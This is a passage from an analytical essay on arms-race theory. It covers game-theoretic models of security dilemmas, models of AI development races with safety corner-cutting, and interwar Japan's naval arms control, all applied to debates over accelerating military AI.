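A lot depends on *d*, the loss from being behind. In the example with costs from 0 to 9, if *d* is 1 instead of 10, the process stops at 5.9 per cent. Jervis describes an American dispute about much the same quantity. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Its supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who disagree about how fast to develop military AI often also disagree about *d*, whether or not they agree about China.

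States that always build weapons need not be expansionist. Baliga and Sjöström count any private benefit from a weapon as a reduction in its cost, such as a leader's enjoyment of prestige or the need to please an important constituency. With military AI, the benefits could include jobs, better logistics and lessons from other countries' wars. A government might adopt it for these reasons alone and start the process shown in the table without wanting anyone's territory.

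Fear of aggression still enters the model through the size of *d*, even when it is not why the first state builds. Falling behind a rival that bought drones to create jobs harms a state only if the rival might also use them. If everyone knew that the rival never would, *d* would be close to zero for most purposes and other states could ignore its purchases.

### How little doubt is enough

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, very few states that always build are enough to make a race inevitable, but only if states are very uncertain about each other's costs. A race can be avoided if each state knows its rival's cost to within a narrow range, and it may be enough for just one state's cost to be known. In the numerical example, if one state's cost is public and above about 1.03, as it is for 89 per cent of states, there is an equilibrium in which that state holds back and so does any rival that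 doesn't always build.

Talk can also help, even though it is free and every state wants to look peaceful. In their solution, states with middling costs of building weapons say they are hawks, while those with the lowest and highest costs say they are doves. If both states say they are hawks, neither builds, because each has shown that it is not the kind that always builds. If one says it is a hawk and the other says it is a dove, both build. If both say they are doves, they usually hold back, but sometimes one is lying and arms alone. Hitler's Germany falsely presented itself as a dove in 1935, when it signed a naval agreement that it did not intend to respect.

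Middling states tell the truth because they care most about matching their rival's choice. On the numbers used above, talk can reduce the chance that both states build from 100 per cent to about 29 per cent, with a further 32 per cent chance that only one builds. If *μ* is 0.05 instead of 0.5, so that always-builders are much rarer, the chance that both build falls to about 8 per cent. None of this is guaranteed, because the states can always ignore each other's messages.

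In *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, Acharya and Ramsay (2013) model a breakdown of cooperation that requires even less doubt, and the doubt is about weapons instead of motives. Two states are unsure whether offence or defence has the advantage. They can cooperate if defence has it, because they are then in a stag hunt, but they will not if offence has it, because they are then in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state makes its own estimate of the balance, and at least one estimate is slightly inaccurate.

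A state whose estimate only just favours defence will worry that its rival's estimate favours offence, so it won't cooperate. A state with a slightly more reassuring estimate will worry that its rival is in that position, so it won't cooperate either. The same worry then arises at ever more reassuring estimates. It can arise even when both states are certain that defence has the advantage, and certain that the other is certain, because at some further step of "I know that you know" they are no longer certain.

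Cooperation always fails in this model if a state needs to be more than about 50 per cent sure of its rival before it will cooperate. If it needs to be 75 per cent sure, for example, each further layer of reasoning in the simplest version raises the estimate it requires by half of the largest possible error, so no estimate is high enough for every layer. Cooperation is possible if the state needs to be only one-third sure.

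Talking does not help these states in any version of the model that Acharya and Ramsay solved, though they could not prove this for every version. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, the states' costs are unrelated, so some states have a reason to say different things from others. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both states are guessing at the same fact, and each wants the other to hold back, regardless of what it plans to do itself.

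For military AI, doubt about the weapons is at least as realistic as doubt about motives. Nobody knows whether AI favours offence, and armed forces test their systems in secret, so they probably reach different estimates. But officials don't work through endless layers of belief. Acharya and Ramsay offer the layers as a metaphor for leaders' deeper fears about each other, and the metaphor is no basis for estimating how much doubt real governments can tolerate.

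There are other reasons not to take these results as descriptions of history. In both models, states make one all-or-nothing choice, whereas real governments arm a little at a time and watch what happens. Baliga and Sjöström also say they assume that mutual distrust is the problem, so their model cannot show whether distrust or aggression causes more wars. Although the models are strong evidence that states seeking only security can end up racing, they are very weak evidence that such races are common.

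### Schweller's objection

The political scientist Randall Schweller attacked the idea of the security dilemma in a 1996 article, "Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias: What Security Dilemma?" He argued that if every state wants only security and every state knows this, none has anything to fear or any need to arm. The neighbours of a state known to be greedy are right to fear it, but they face an ordinary threat rather than a dilemma. On this view, the security dilemma depends on the existence of aggressors, even though the theory leaves them out.

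Baliga and Sjöström's model gives Schweller some support. If *μ* is exactly zero, no state gains by being armed alone, and there is an equilibrium in which nobody builds. In the example with costs from 0 to 9, that equilibrium disappears with any positive *μ*. So the race does depend on the possibility of a state that would build regardless, but it can happen even when both states are harmless.

Schweller's first case also requires states to know each other's motives, which they usually cannot. Even a state that knew its rival's present aims perfectly could not be sure of its future aims, since a contented government cannot bind its successors. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats this uncertainty as one that states can never eliminate. A state may therefore arm against a rival that is not greedy now and never becomes greedy.

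The second case is also oversimplified, because some greedy states are afraid too, and a greedy state can change how others behave towards it. A pure security seeker normally sees no value in expansion, but if its neighbour is greedy, it may want to seize territory to protect itself. Its situation then changes from a stag hunt to a prisoner's dilemma, and other states may struggle to tell which of the two is the aggressor.

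In Acharya and Ramsay's model, states can race even when they know that both want only security. This seems harder to reconcile with Schweller's argument, but the model assumes that when offence has the advantage, each state gains by exploiting a rival that cooperates. A state that gets nothing from conquest itself would do this only for safety, which it needs only if the rival might attack. The payoffs therefore already include the fear that Schweller says must have a source.

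The first premise, that an arms race needs at least one expansionist state, is therefore too strong. A weaker version is defensible: an arms race needs at least one state that a rival suspects is expansionist or may become so later. This too is doubtful if states arm for prestige or jobs, or if they are unsure whether new weapons favour the attacker. But even then, it is hard to explain why the rival's weapons matter unless someone might use them aggressively.

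Under the weaker premise, a status-quo power has to be confident that its rival is also content, and has to expect the rival to have the same confidence in it. Showing that the rival is content is no longer enough.

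## How much expansionist aims add to arming

Uncertainty about a rival's aims can start an arms race between two states that want only security. Removing that uncertainty helps show how much expansionist aims add. In *Arming and Arms Races*, the Stanford political scientist James Fearon (2011) models two states that know each other's aims, arm over many rounds and can attack at any time. The paper is an unfinished draft and omits one proof.

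Fearon developed his model because he thought earlier models all lacked something essential. In Lewis Richardson's 1919 equations, states respond to each other automatically rather than making decisions. Models based on the prisoner's dilemma let states make choices about arming but never let them use the weapons, so a state that falls behind always survives to catch up.

### How the model works

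In each round, both states decide at the same time whether to build one unit of arms. They then see what the other has done and decide whether to attack. Arms accumulate and never wear out. A war eliminates the loser for good. Five quantities determine what the states do:

- *v* is the income each state receives in every round.
- *c* is the cost of building one unit.
- *δ* is patience, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a state puts on the next round compared with this one.
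- *β* is the value of conquest. After winning a war, a state receives *v*(1 + *β*) in every round instead of *v*.
- *n* is how decisive an arms advantage is. A state with twice as many arms as its rival wins two wars in three if *n* is 1, and four in five if *n* is 2.

Suppose both states have *a* units. One of them could "break out" by building another unit while its rival does not, and then attack. This costs *c* now, in return for a chance of the larger income later. Breaking out is not worthwhile if

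(*a* + 1)ⁿ / ((*a* + 1)ⁿ + *a*ⁿ) ≤ (*δv* + *c*(1 − *δ*)) / (*δv*(1 + *β*)).

The left side is the chance of winning after breaking out. It falls towards one half as *a* grows, because one extra unit matters less between two large forces. The right side is the minimum chance of winning that makes an attack worth the risk, and it falls as conquest becomes more valuable. The states arm up to the lowest level at which the condition holds.

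*β* is only a rough measure of expansionist aims, because Fearon also uses it to represent the cost of war. A state that badly wanted its neighbour's land could still have a *β* near zero if the neighbour had nuclear weapons. *β* is also fixed from the start, so a state in the model cannot become more aggressive because its rival's build-up frightens it. The model therefore leaves out much of what worried Jervis and Glaser.

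### What a change in aims does

In one of Fearon's examples, *v* is 1, *c* is 0.5, *δ* is 0.9, *n* is 1 and *β* is 0.8. With these values, a state attacks only if it has at least a 58.6 per cent chance of winning. A state that breaks out is certain to win if neither side had arms before. Its chance is 67 per cent if each had one unit, 60 per cent if each had two and 57 per cent if each had three. Because 57 per cent is below the level needed for an attack, both states build for three rounds and stop.

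If *β* is 0.4, a state needs a 75 per cent chance of victory, and one round of building is enough to keep the peace. If *β* is below about 0.056, neither state builds at all. A unit costs 0.5 once, while conquest yields *β* in every later round, which at this level of patience is worth 9*β* today. Below the threshold, 9*β* is less than 0.5, so even a certain victory would be worth less than the weapon costs.

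However, states may prefer to fight at even odds immediately rather than complete the build-up if reaching a stable level would cost too much. Fearon shows that this happens when *c*(1 − *δ*ᵃ⁻¹) is greater than *v*(1 − *β*)/2, where *a* is now the stable level. Together, the two conditions give the following results for the example.

| Value of conquest (*β*) | What both states do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.056 | Never arm |
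| 0.056 to 0.58 | Build for one round, then stop |
| 0.58 to 0.76 | Build for two rounds, then stop |
| 0.76 to 0.81 | Build for three rounds, then stop |
| Above 0.81 | Build once and go to war |

In this example, the value of conquest can rise tenfold, from 0.056 to 0.56, without increasing either side's forces. Above 0.81, stronger expansionist aims lead to war instead of a longer race. The exact numbers apply only here, but the example shows that a state's arming need not increase steadily with its desire for territory.

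In a simpler version of the model, expansionist aims affect whether the states arm but not how much. An attacker is certain to win if it has at least *m* times as many arms as the defender, and certain to lose otherwise. Once *β* is high enough to make conquest worth the cost of a weapon, each state builds the smallest whole number of weapons greater than 1/(*m* − 1). If an attacker needs a three-to-one advantage, the states stop after one round. If it needs only 1.1 to one, they build for 11 rounds, and if any advantage is enough, they never stop.

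### What a change in technology does

If *β* is still 0.8 but *n* is 2, an arms advantage counts for more. The stable level then rises from three units each to six, even though the states' aims have not changed. States that start with no arms would rather fight at once than pay for six rounds of building, but states that already have four or five units will build up to six.

New technology has less effect when conquest is worth less. At a *β* of 0.4, raising *n* from 1 to 2 adds only one round of building, and the states still don't fight. When *β* is below 0.056, raising *n* adds nothing. Within this model, new technology can start a race between states whose modest ambitions had not caused one before, but not between states that have nothing to gain from conquest.

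Real states already have arms, so Fearon suggests thinking of them as staying at a stable level of arming until something disturbs it, such as a new regime with greater ambitions or a technology that helps attackers. Military AI could be such a technology. If it were, states would arm more even though no state's intentions had changed.

Secrecy has a similar effect. A round in the model represents the time a state can build before its rival notices and responds, so a state can gain a bigger advantage by breaking out if its rival is worse at intelligence gathering. Both states then need more arms to feel safe. This is a reason to expect military AI to require a larger safety margin than ships or tanks, since software can improve without outsiders noticing.

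States don't automatically reduce their arms when their aims become less expansionist. Suppose that forces cost money to maintain, and that two states with four units each could now both be safe with three. If one cut its force alone, the other would have four units against three and might attack, so they would have to cut together. Fearon thinks arms control could help here, even though it cannot prevent the original build-up in his model. The states would not need an agreement to cut from higher levels down to four units each, because a one-unit lead matters less between larger forces.

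Upkeep also gives a state that wants no territory a possible reason to attack, because eliminating its rival would let it stop paying for a large force. But with the example's other numbers and one unit on each side, upkeep would have to take about 39 per cent of a state's income to make attacking worthwhile. Few governments spend close to that on their armed forces in peacetime, so this is a weak objection to the premise that an arms race needs an expansionist state.

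The 2011 model leaves out any advantage from striking first. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* builds on a later Fearon model that includes an attacker's advantage, and examines both war and peace. As attacking gets easier, states at peace must spend more on arms to deter each other, which leaves them both worse off. If attacking becomes easy enough, peace breaks down. But if attackers already have the advantage when war comes, making attack even easier reduces spending on arms, because being the attacker then matters more than having a slightly larger force. Wars also become shorter and cheaper.

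States therefore do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and wars are long. Bressler and colleagues cite Qin Shi Huang, who used better siege technology and military organisation to conquer all of China in nine years, after more than two centuries of war between rival states. Their measure of how well states do averages winners and losers, so it can hide the losses of states like those Qin eliminated. They also warn that governments often expect quick victories and don't get them, as Iraq found after invading Iran in 1980. If AI greatly favoured attackers, the result might therefore be a short race and a war, whereas a moderate advantage would make a long and expensive race more likely.

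### When only one state is expansionist

So far both states have wanted each other's territory equally. Fearon also considers an expansionist state facing a status-quo state, for which *β* is zero. The status-quo state would arm only to deter an attack. If the status-quo state were certain to arm, the expansionist state would have no reason to build weapons it could never use profitably. But if the expansionist state were certain not to build, the status-quo state could save its money too, and then the expansionist state would want to build after all.

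Neither state can therefore be completely predictable, and in the model's solution each builds weapons with some probability. Fearon interprets these probabilities as small differences between leaders that outsiders cannot see, such as how much risk a government will accept to save money, rather than as leaders choosing at random.

The two probabilities are very different. In one example (*v* = 1, *c* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.85, *n* = 1, and *β* = 0.8 for the expansionist state), the status-quo state builds in the first round 89 per cent of the time and the expansionist state about 1 per cent of the time. If neither builds, they face the same choice again. The possible outcomes are:

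| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The status-quo state alone builds one unit, and peace follows | 98.6% |
| Both build one unit, the status-quo state builds another, and peace follows | 1.2% |
| Both build two units, and peace follows | 0.04% |
| The expansionist state gets ahead and attacks | 0.18% |

When only one state is expansionist, the status-quo state has at least as many arms as its rival whenever there is peace, because only it has an attack to deter. With the same numbers, two status-quo states would build nothing and two expansionist states would build two units each. In the mixed case, the status-quo state builds about 1.01 units on average and the expansionist state about 0.015.

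Both states arm in only about one case in eighty, so this is hardly an arms race in the ordinary sense. If aims are known and states arm only to conquer or deter, the premise that a race needs at least one expansionist state is true, but a race usually needs two.

The aggressor in the model hardly ever arms, which is odd. Fearon concedes in a footnote that rulers may favour expansion for domestic reasons that also lead them to build large armies, whether or not they could conquer anything. A government that relies on generals, arms manufacturers or nationalist voters would keep arming even if its rival was certain to match it. The model leaves out such motives, so it probably understates how much expansionist states arm, and perhaps also how much their neighbours must arm in response.

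Reducing the expansionist state's ambitions can make war more likely. In another of Fearon's examples, lowering *β* from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the chance of war from 0.6 to 1.5 per cent. This happens because, once both states have built one unit, the status-quo state becomes much more willing to risk war to save money, and its chance of building in a given round drops from 37.5 to about 6 per cent. The effect holds only for some values of *β*, and peace is certain if *β* is low enough.

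### What this means for a status-quo power

In the four-step argument, a status-quo power that faces no expansionist rival, or only a weak one, has less reason to accelerate. Fearon's model supports this inference when the rival is not expansionist at all, because the power then has nothing to deter and no military reason to arm.

However, the argument for arming less depends entirely on the rival having no expansionist aims, not on the state's own contentment. If the rival is expansionist, a contented state has more reason to arm than the rival does, and arming less would be the opposite of what it should do. A state in Ukraine's position would be foolish to arm less just because it had no plans for conquest itself.

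In Fearon's model, a status-quo state needs only enough arms to make an attack unattractive, and further units gain it nothing. Even if Dodge and Hochberg are right that China is revisionist, the model implies at most that the United States should make sure it has enough, not that it should arm as fast as it can. How much is enough is hard to judge for military AI because nobody can count a rival's algorithms, and this uncertainty is a better argument for a margin of safety than China's aims are.

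The words "or only a weak one" have less formal support. If two expansionist states differ in how fast they can build, the faster one attacks at the outset if its speed advantage, raised to the power *n*, exceeds 1/*β*. With *β* at 0.8 and *n* at 1, it needs to build only 25 per cent faster. But Fearon does not work out what happens when a rich status-quo state faces a poorer expansionist one, which is how many Americans saw the Cold War. He points out that wealth lets a state arm faster but also makes it a more attractive target.

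In these results, when only one state is expansionist, the better-armed state is nearly always the one that wants no territory. An observer who took the larger force as a sign of aggression would almost always accuse the wrong state. The results therefore also weaken the premise that a state's conduct reveals its aims.

Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, reaches a similar but more guarded result in a model where states also compete over other international issues. If one state starts to value territory more, its rival's arms level "tends to" rise, according to a correction published that year. A footnote draws a parallel with David Lake's argument that democracies can be "powerful pacifists", with strong armed forces but little interest in taking land. The published article therefore gives no reason to abandon the draft's main lesson that a state's arms depend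 heavily on what its rival wants.

### Enmity and cutting corners

In Fearon's models, weapons cost money but never malfunction, leak or start a war by mistake. A state can speed up its military AI by testing it less, so a model of military AI also needs to include the risk of an accident.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, for example, there is a 70 per cent chance that its AI works and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster.

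A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a working AI. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team's level of care equals its lead divided by enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader takes only a quarter of the possible precautions, because if it took more, the second team would benefit from cutting corners to overtake it. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2, the second team has little reason to take that risk, so the leader can take every precaution.

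The size of the effect depends on what the teams know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams whose capabilities can be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Enmity (*e*) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Lower enmity never raises the risk of disaster, but it reduces the risk much less when each team knows only its own capability, which is probably the most realistic case for rival armed forces. With enmity of 0.5 and no information about capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 per cent. A coalition of contented states that developed military AI separately might therefore be less safe than one that worked together, which is what Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

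Enmity, *e* in the model, can have causes other than expansionism. A state will dread a rival's success if the rival wants its territory, but it may also dread it because it hates the rival's ideology or wants the prestige of winning. A state that hopes to use its own lead for conquest also has a lot to lose if another state wins the race. So *e* combines a state's own aims with its fears about its rival's. Because every team in the model has the same *e*, the model cannot show which side would cut corners if only one were expansionist.

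*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to two states competing for a dangerous military technology. The state with the higher score always wins in the original model, but in this version the weaker state can win by luck, and a separate parameter sets how decisive a lead is. States still take fewer precautions when enmity is higher. For example, when a lead is completely decisive, a state that is 0.3 ahead takes a third of the possible precautions if enmity is 0.9 and all of them if enmity is 0.3.

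When a lead is hardly decisive, both states take every precaution, however much they dislike each other. As in Fearon's model, bad intentions do the most harm when the technology rewards a small advantage. This matters for military AI because armies in what Scharre calls an adoption competition may gain little from being slightly ahead in software.

The atomic bomb is one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustrations. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the American government was preparing to spend heavily. But publishing results shows how open the scientists were, and is only weak evidence of how careful they were. A better example is the first test, which the Americans went ahead with while some physicists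 still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though calculations had shown this was improbable.

Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. That knowledge would hardly have improved his opinion of Germany's aims, so his reason for supporting the bomb depended on how capable Germany was. This is the best case for keeping "or only a weak one" in the third premise.

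In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version in which the loser's tests add to the danger. Both states then take less care, because a state that slows down bears all of the disadvantage but shares the benefit with its rival. This version is closer to military AI, where several armed forces will use the technology regardless of who is ahead.

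A state that lags behind its rival may be particularly dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait until they understand a technology better. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it uses a risky version while still behind. Making the technology safer can backfire, since states may respond by using versions they would otherwise have considered too risky.

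These models assume a disaster that hurts both sides, so whether they apply to a particular military system depends on who would suffer if it failed. An AI system that mistook an exercise for an attack and started a war would fit that assumption. A badly tested drone that crashed on its own troops would hurt only its owner's side, giving the owner a strong reason to test it properly even in a race with a hated rival. The models also assume a race with a winner, which suits a sudden breakthrough better than the gradual adoption of AI in logistics or intelligence.

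Some newer work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, attributes more to rivalry than its mathematics supports. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a "rivalry coefficient" times its rival's capability, and concludes that rivalry forces states to cut safety to the minimum. But a state cannot choose its rival's capability. Even if the coefficient were zero, meaning no hostility, the state would gain by cutting safety to increase its own capability, because the formula assumes that states ignore the danger of doing so.

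*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a shared danger in its model of an AGI race between the United States and China. But it treats the two countries as identical, so it cannot show what would change if only one were expansionist. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A state that fears the technology itself enough may have reason to stop even when it does not trust its rival's intentions.

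## Interwar Japan and the Pacific naval race

Japan accepted limits on its navy in 1922 and 1930, rejected them in 1936 and attacked the United States in 1941. Geography did not change over this period, and most admirals still regarded battleships as the core of a fleet. If Japan's aims changed while technology stayed roughly the same, this is about as close as history comes to a test of the claim that expansionist aims drive arms races.

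### The race that stopped

By 1920 the United States, Japan and Britain were in a naval arms race. President Woodrow Wilson had called for "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" and refused to cut the naval building programme when the First World War ended. Japan's parliament approved a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers. British admirals wanted new ships to match the Americans, although Britain had no territorial quarrel with the United States.

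In The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, John Maurer of the US Naval War College describes what the naval buildup cost Japan. The naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, or about 34 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. By then it made up almost a third of government spending. The economy shrank by more than 8 per cent in 1921. Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister who had won approval for the new fleet, said he was at his "wit's end" over the expense.

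President Warren Harding invited the naval powers to a conference in Washington in November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, his secretary of state, opened it by naming the ships that each country should scrap or stop building. Harding intended to race if the others refused, and the United States could afford a race better than any other country.

The treaty printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each and Japan 315,000 tons, a ratio of 5:5:3. The same ratio applied to aircraft carriers. The treaty named every capital ship each country could keep. Governments had to sink the rest, break them up or use them as targets, except for a few hulls they could convert into carriers.

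Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent of American strength, because both navies expected to fight a major battle after an American advance across the Pacific. Kato settled for 60 per cent in exchange for a ban on new bases and fortifications on most of the three powers' Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines but not Hawaii, so that an American fleet would reach Japanese waters without a strong base nearby. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, notes that under these limits the three fleets could hardly attack one another.

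By restricting bases, the treaty gave the defender an advantage. In Jervis's theory, a state can feel safe with fewer weapons than its rival when defense has the advantage. The treaty also left Japan dominant in the western Pacific. An expansionist Japan would have had good reasons to sign, so its signature is poor evidence that it was content.

### The limits break down

The Washington treaty did not limit the total number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, and a conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to do so. At London in 1930, American and Japanese negotiators agreed that Japan could have 69.75 per cent of American tonnage in these smaller ships. Japan would eventually have little more than 60 per cent of American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but it would have 72.2 per cent in 1935 because the Americans agreed not to finish their last heavy cruisers until 1938. The powers also agreed not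 to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*.

Admiral Kanji Kato, the naval chief of staff, fought the compromise. When Japan accepted the Washington ratio, he had declared that "war with America starts today!" The prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, replied that rejecting the London terms would start an arms race that Japan could not win. Hamaguchi prevailed with the emperor's help, but six weeks afterward a gunman shot him, and he later died. Kanji Kato's allies gradually drove the treaty's supporters out of influential navy posts.

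In September 1931 Japanese army officers began the conquest of Manchuria, in north-eastern China. Japan then left the League of Nations and demanded a "common upper limit", which would allow it a navy as large as Britain's or America's. In December 1934 it gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. A second London conference opened a year later, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. Evening Post's *Japan's Withdrawal* (1936) reports that they said Japan did not have "the slightest wish to embark upon an armament race". The navy then secretly built the Yamato class, the most powerful battleships in the world.

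The United States was slow to build the warships that the naval treaties allowed it. In the 1920s Congress authorised eight large cruisers but at first paid for only two. Franklin Roosevelt ordered nearly a quarter of a billion dollars of naval building soon after he took office in 1933, and in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft over eight years. In July 1940, a few weeks after Germany defeated France, Congress voted to enlarge the navy by about 70 per cent. A year later Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, which cut off Japan's supply of American oil.

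These decisions changed Japan's strength relative to the United States:

| Date | Japan's strength as a share of America's | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 60% | Capital ships and carriers under the treaty |
| 1930 | 69.75% | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines under the treaty |
| 1935 | 72.2% | Heavy cruisers, as the 1930 negotiators planned |
| Late 1941 | 70–75% | Warships in general, by the Japanese navy's estimate |
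| 1943 | About 50% | The Japanese navy's forecast in 1941 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | The same forecast |

The rows measure different things, so only the last three can be compared with one another. Those three show that the Japanese navy was stronger at the end of 1941 than it ever expected to be again.

### Did Japan's aims change?

Maurer argues that Japan's expansionist intentions did drive the naval race. Tomosaburo Kato thought avoiding war with America through diplomacy was "the essence of national defense". Korekiyo Takahashi, who became prime minister as the Washington conference began, wanted restraint in China and more money for education and infrastructure. By the mid-1930s, in Maurer's account, militarists with "dreams of empire" had taken control and rejected naval limits because they hindered expansion.

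Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (1934) that groups in the army, the navy and the patriotic societies hoped to dominate China, the Philippines, Siam, the Dutch East Indies and the Soviet Pacific coast. They meant to proceed one step at a time, as in Korea and Manchuria, pausing to consolidate.

The ratios are more evidence that safety was not Japan's only aim. A 5:3 ratio held Japan to 60 per cent of American strength, but it also prevented the United States from using its far larger economy to pull further ahead. By leaving the treaty, Japan lost that protection and released the Americans from the ban on fortifying their islands. A government that cared only about being safe from the American fleet should have fought hard to keep the treaty. However, Congress might not have respected the old limits after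 the fall of France, when it wanted fleets for two oceans.

Japan showed expansionist aims before the 1930s, which is a problem for the idea that it was content in the 1920s and greedy only afterward. It already ruled Korea and Taiwan in 1921, and in 1915 it had presented China with twenty-one demands for economic and political privileges. Maurer himself says a strong fleet was attractive partly because it would let Japan act more forcefully on the Asian mainland while the Americans kept their distance.

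The keenest advocates of a naval race did not change their minds either. Kanji Kato wanted 70 per cent in 1922 and still wanted it in 1930. His superiors could overrule him in 1922, but by 1935 nobody dared to. In February 1936, rebel soldiers murdered Takahashi, who was by then finance minister and still resisting military spending. Benjamin Fordham suggests that assassinations helped select leaders who valued great-power status so much that they would start a war many of them expected to lose (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*).

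A state's aims can therefore change when different people take charge, even if no one changes their mind. This makes it harder to infer a rival's intentions from its conduct. Observers who judged Japan by its diplomats in 1930 would have been wrong about the country within two years, even though they had understood the diplomats correctly. Grew's warning that the armed forces could override the government was more useful than any description of what the cabinet wanted.

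Politicians in the 1920s also had a strong economic reason for restraint, because they thought that cutting arms spending would make their countries more prosperous. By the mid-1930s many thought that government spending, even on warships, would end the Depression. Comparing the two decades therefore does not isolate the effect of states' aims, because economic incentives also changed between 1921 and 1936.

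### Blockade, trade and status

Some historians trace Japan's expansion to fear. According to Maiolo's *Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War*, soldiers everywhere concluded that Germany had lost in 1918 because its economy and morale gave way, partly under blockade, and that a country would need its own food, iron, coal and oil to fight the next war. Maiolo distinguishes "arms in breadth", meaning forces ready to fight, from "arms in depth", meaning an economy able to sustain them.

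Japan was badly short of the second kind. Lehmann (2009) notes that Japan got 80 per cent of its oil from the United States in the 1930s. The officers who seized Manchuria wanted its raw materials and planned to build heavy industry there. Maiolo calls the conquest "a direct reply to Russia's first Five-Year Plan", the crash industrialisation programme that Stalin began in 1928. On this account, the Soviet Union moved first, and it was itself preparing for a war it considered inevitable.

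Fear of the Soviet Union explains Japan's actions in Manchuria much better than its naval buildup. Factories in Manchuria could supply an army facing Siberia, but Japan did not need parity with the American battle fleet to stop Soviet tanks. Even in Manchuria, Japan responded to Soviet industry by seizing Chinese land, and China's loss was the same whether Japanese officers acted from fear or ambition.

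The conquest didn't make Japan safer, either. The Soviet Union responded by speeding up its military buildup along the Manchurian border. Full-scale war with China from 1937 then consumed the resources that planners had meant to invest in industry. Japan's position somewhat resembled Britain's with its buffers around India, except that Japan had taken the land to get oil and metal, and defending it required more of both.

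The political scientist Dale Copeland emphasises trade. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) explains that Copeland thinks economic dependence encourages peace when a state expects trade to continue and can encourage war when it does not. This would account for Japan's cooperation in the 1920s and its search for an empire after the Depression, when other countries raised trade barriers. Open markets in the 1920s also came closest to the guarantee of supplies that Jervis thought would satisfy a security seeker.

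The theory fits 1941 best, when American oil had stopped arriving and Japan's reserves would last two years at most. It fits the naval dispute of 1934–36 less well, because the oil was still arriving then. The cut-off was also a response to Japan's conquests, so Japan helped to create the danger it feared. In the same roundtable, Fordham criticises Copeland for studying only crises, wars and the periods before them, which leaves out states that depended on trade and stayed at peace.

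Status mattered more in the dispute over ratios. Dingman writes that by 1936 navies had become "measuring sticks of safety and status", and that the British and Americans refused parity partly because they believed in their greater power and perhaps their racial superiority. When Japan left the conference, its spokesman blamed the other powers' refusal to concede equality, according to *Japan Withdraws*, a newspaper report from the time.

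Japan could hardly have afforded the naval parity it demanded. Grew calculated that the army and navy were already taking about 47 per cent of the 1935–36 budget, and that the national debt was approaching a year's national income. He also noticed that naval officials and newspapers insisted Japan could not defend itself without parity, while the same newspapers boasted that its navy could easily beat the American one. Pride was part of the demand, but an equal Japanese fleet would also have been much stronger than the American one in Asia, because the United States had two oceans to guard.

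The army and the navy also competed for money and prestige. Grew and the Dutch minister in Tokyo thought the navy wanted to match the army's success in Manchuria to avoid losing public standing. The minister even believed the navy capable of seizing Guam. Motives like these could have made Japan one of the states Baliga and Sjöström describe that arm whatever their rivals do.

No single motive fully explains Japan's behavior. Fear of blockade helps explain why Japan wanted Manchuria, and status and rivalry between the army and navy help explain why it wanted battleships. Even so, Japan after 1931 was closest to Glaser's state that is both greedy and afraid, not to a status-quo state.

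### A spiral or a late start?

In *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, Maiolo disagrees with the usual lesson of the 1930s, that Britain, France and the United States armed too little and too late. He defines an arms race as intense military competition that no single participant can control, and argues that the great powers were in one by 1936, when world military spending had tripled in three years. His definition assumes part of his conclusion, but he also describes how the powers lost control.

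A state that starts arming early gains a lead, which begins to shrink as its rivals respond. It cannot restart the race, so its leaders come to feel that they must fight now or never. Maiolo thinks this happened in Berlin in 1939, in Rome in 1940 and in Tokyo in 1941.

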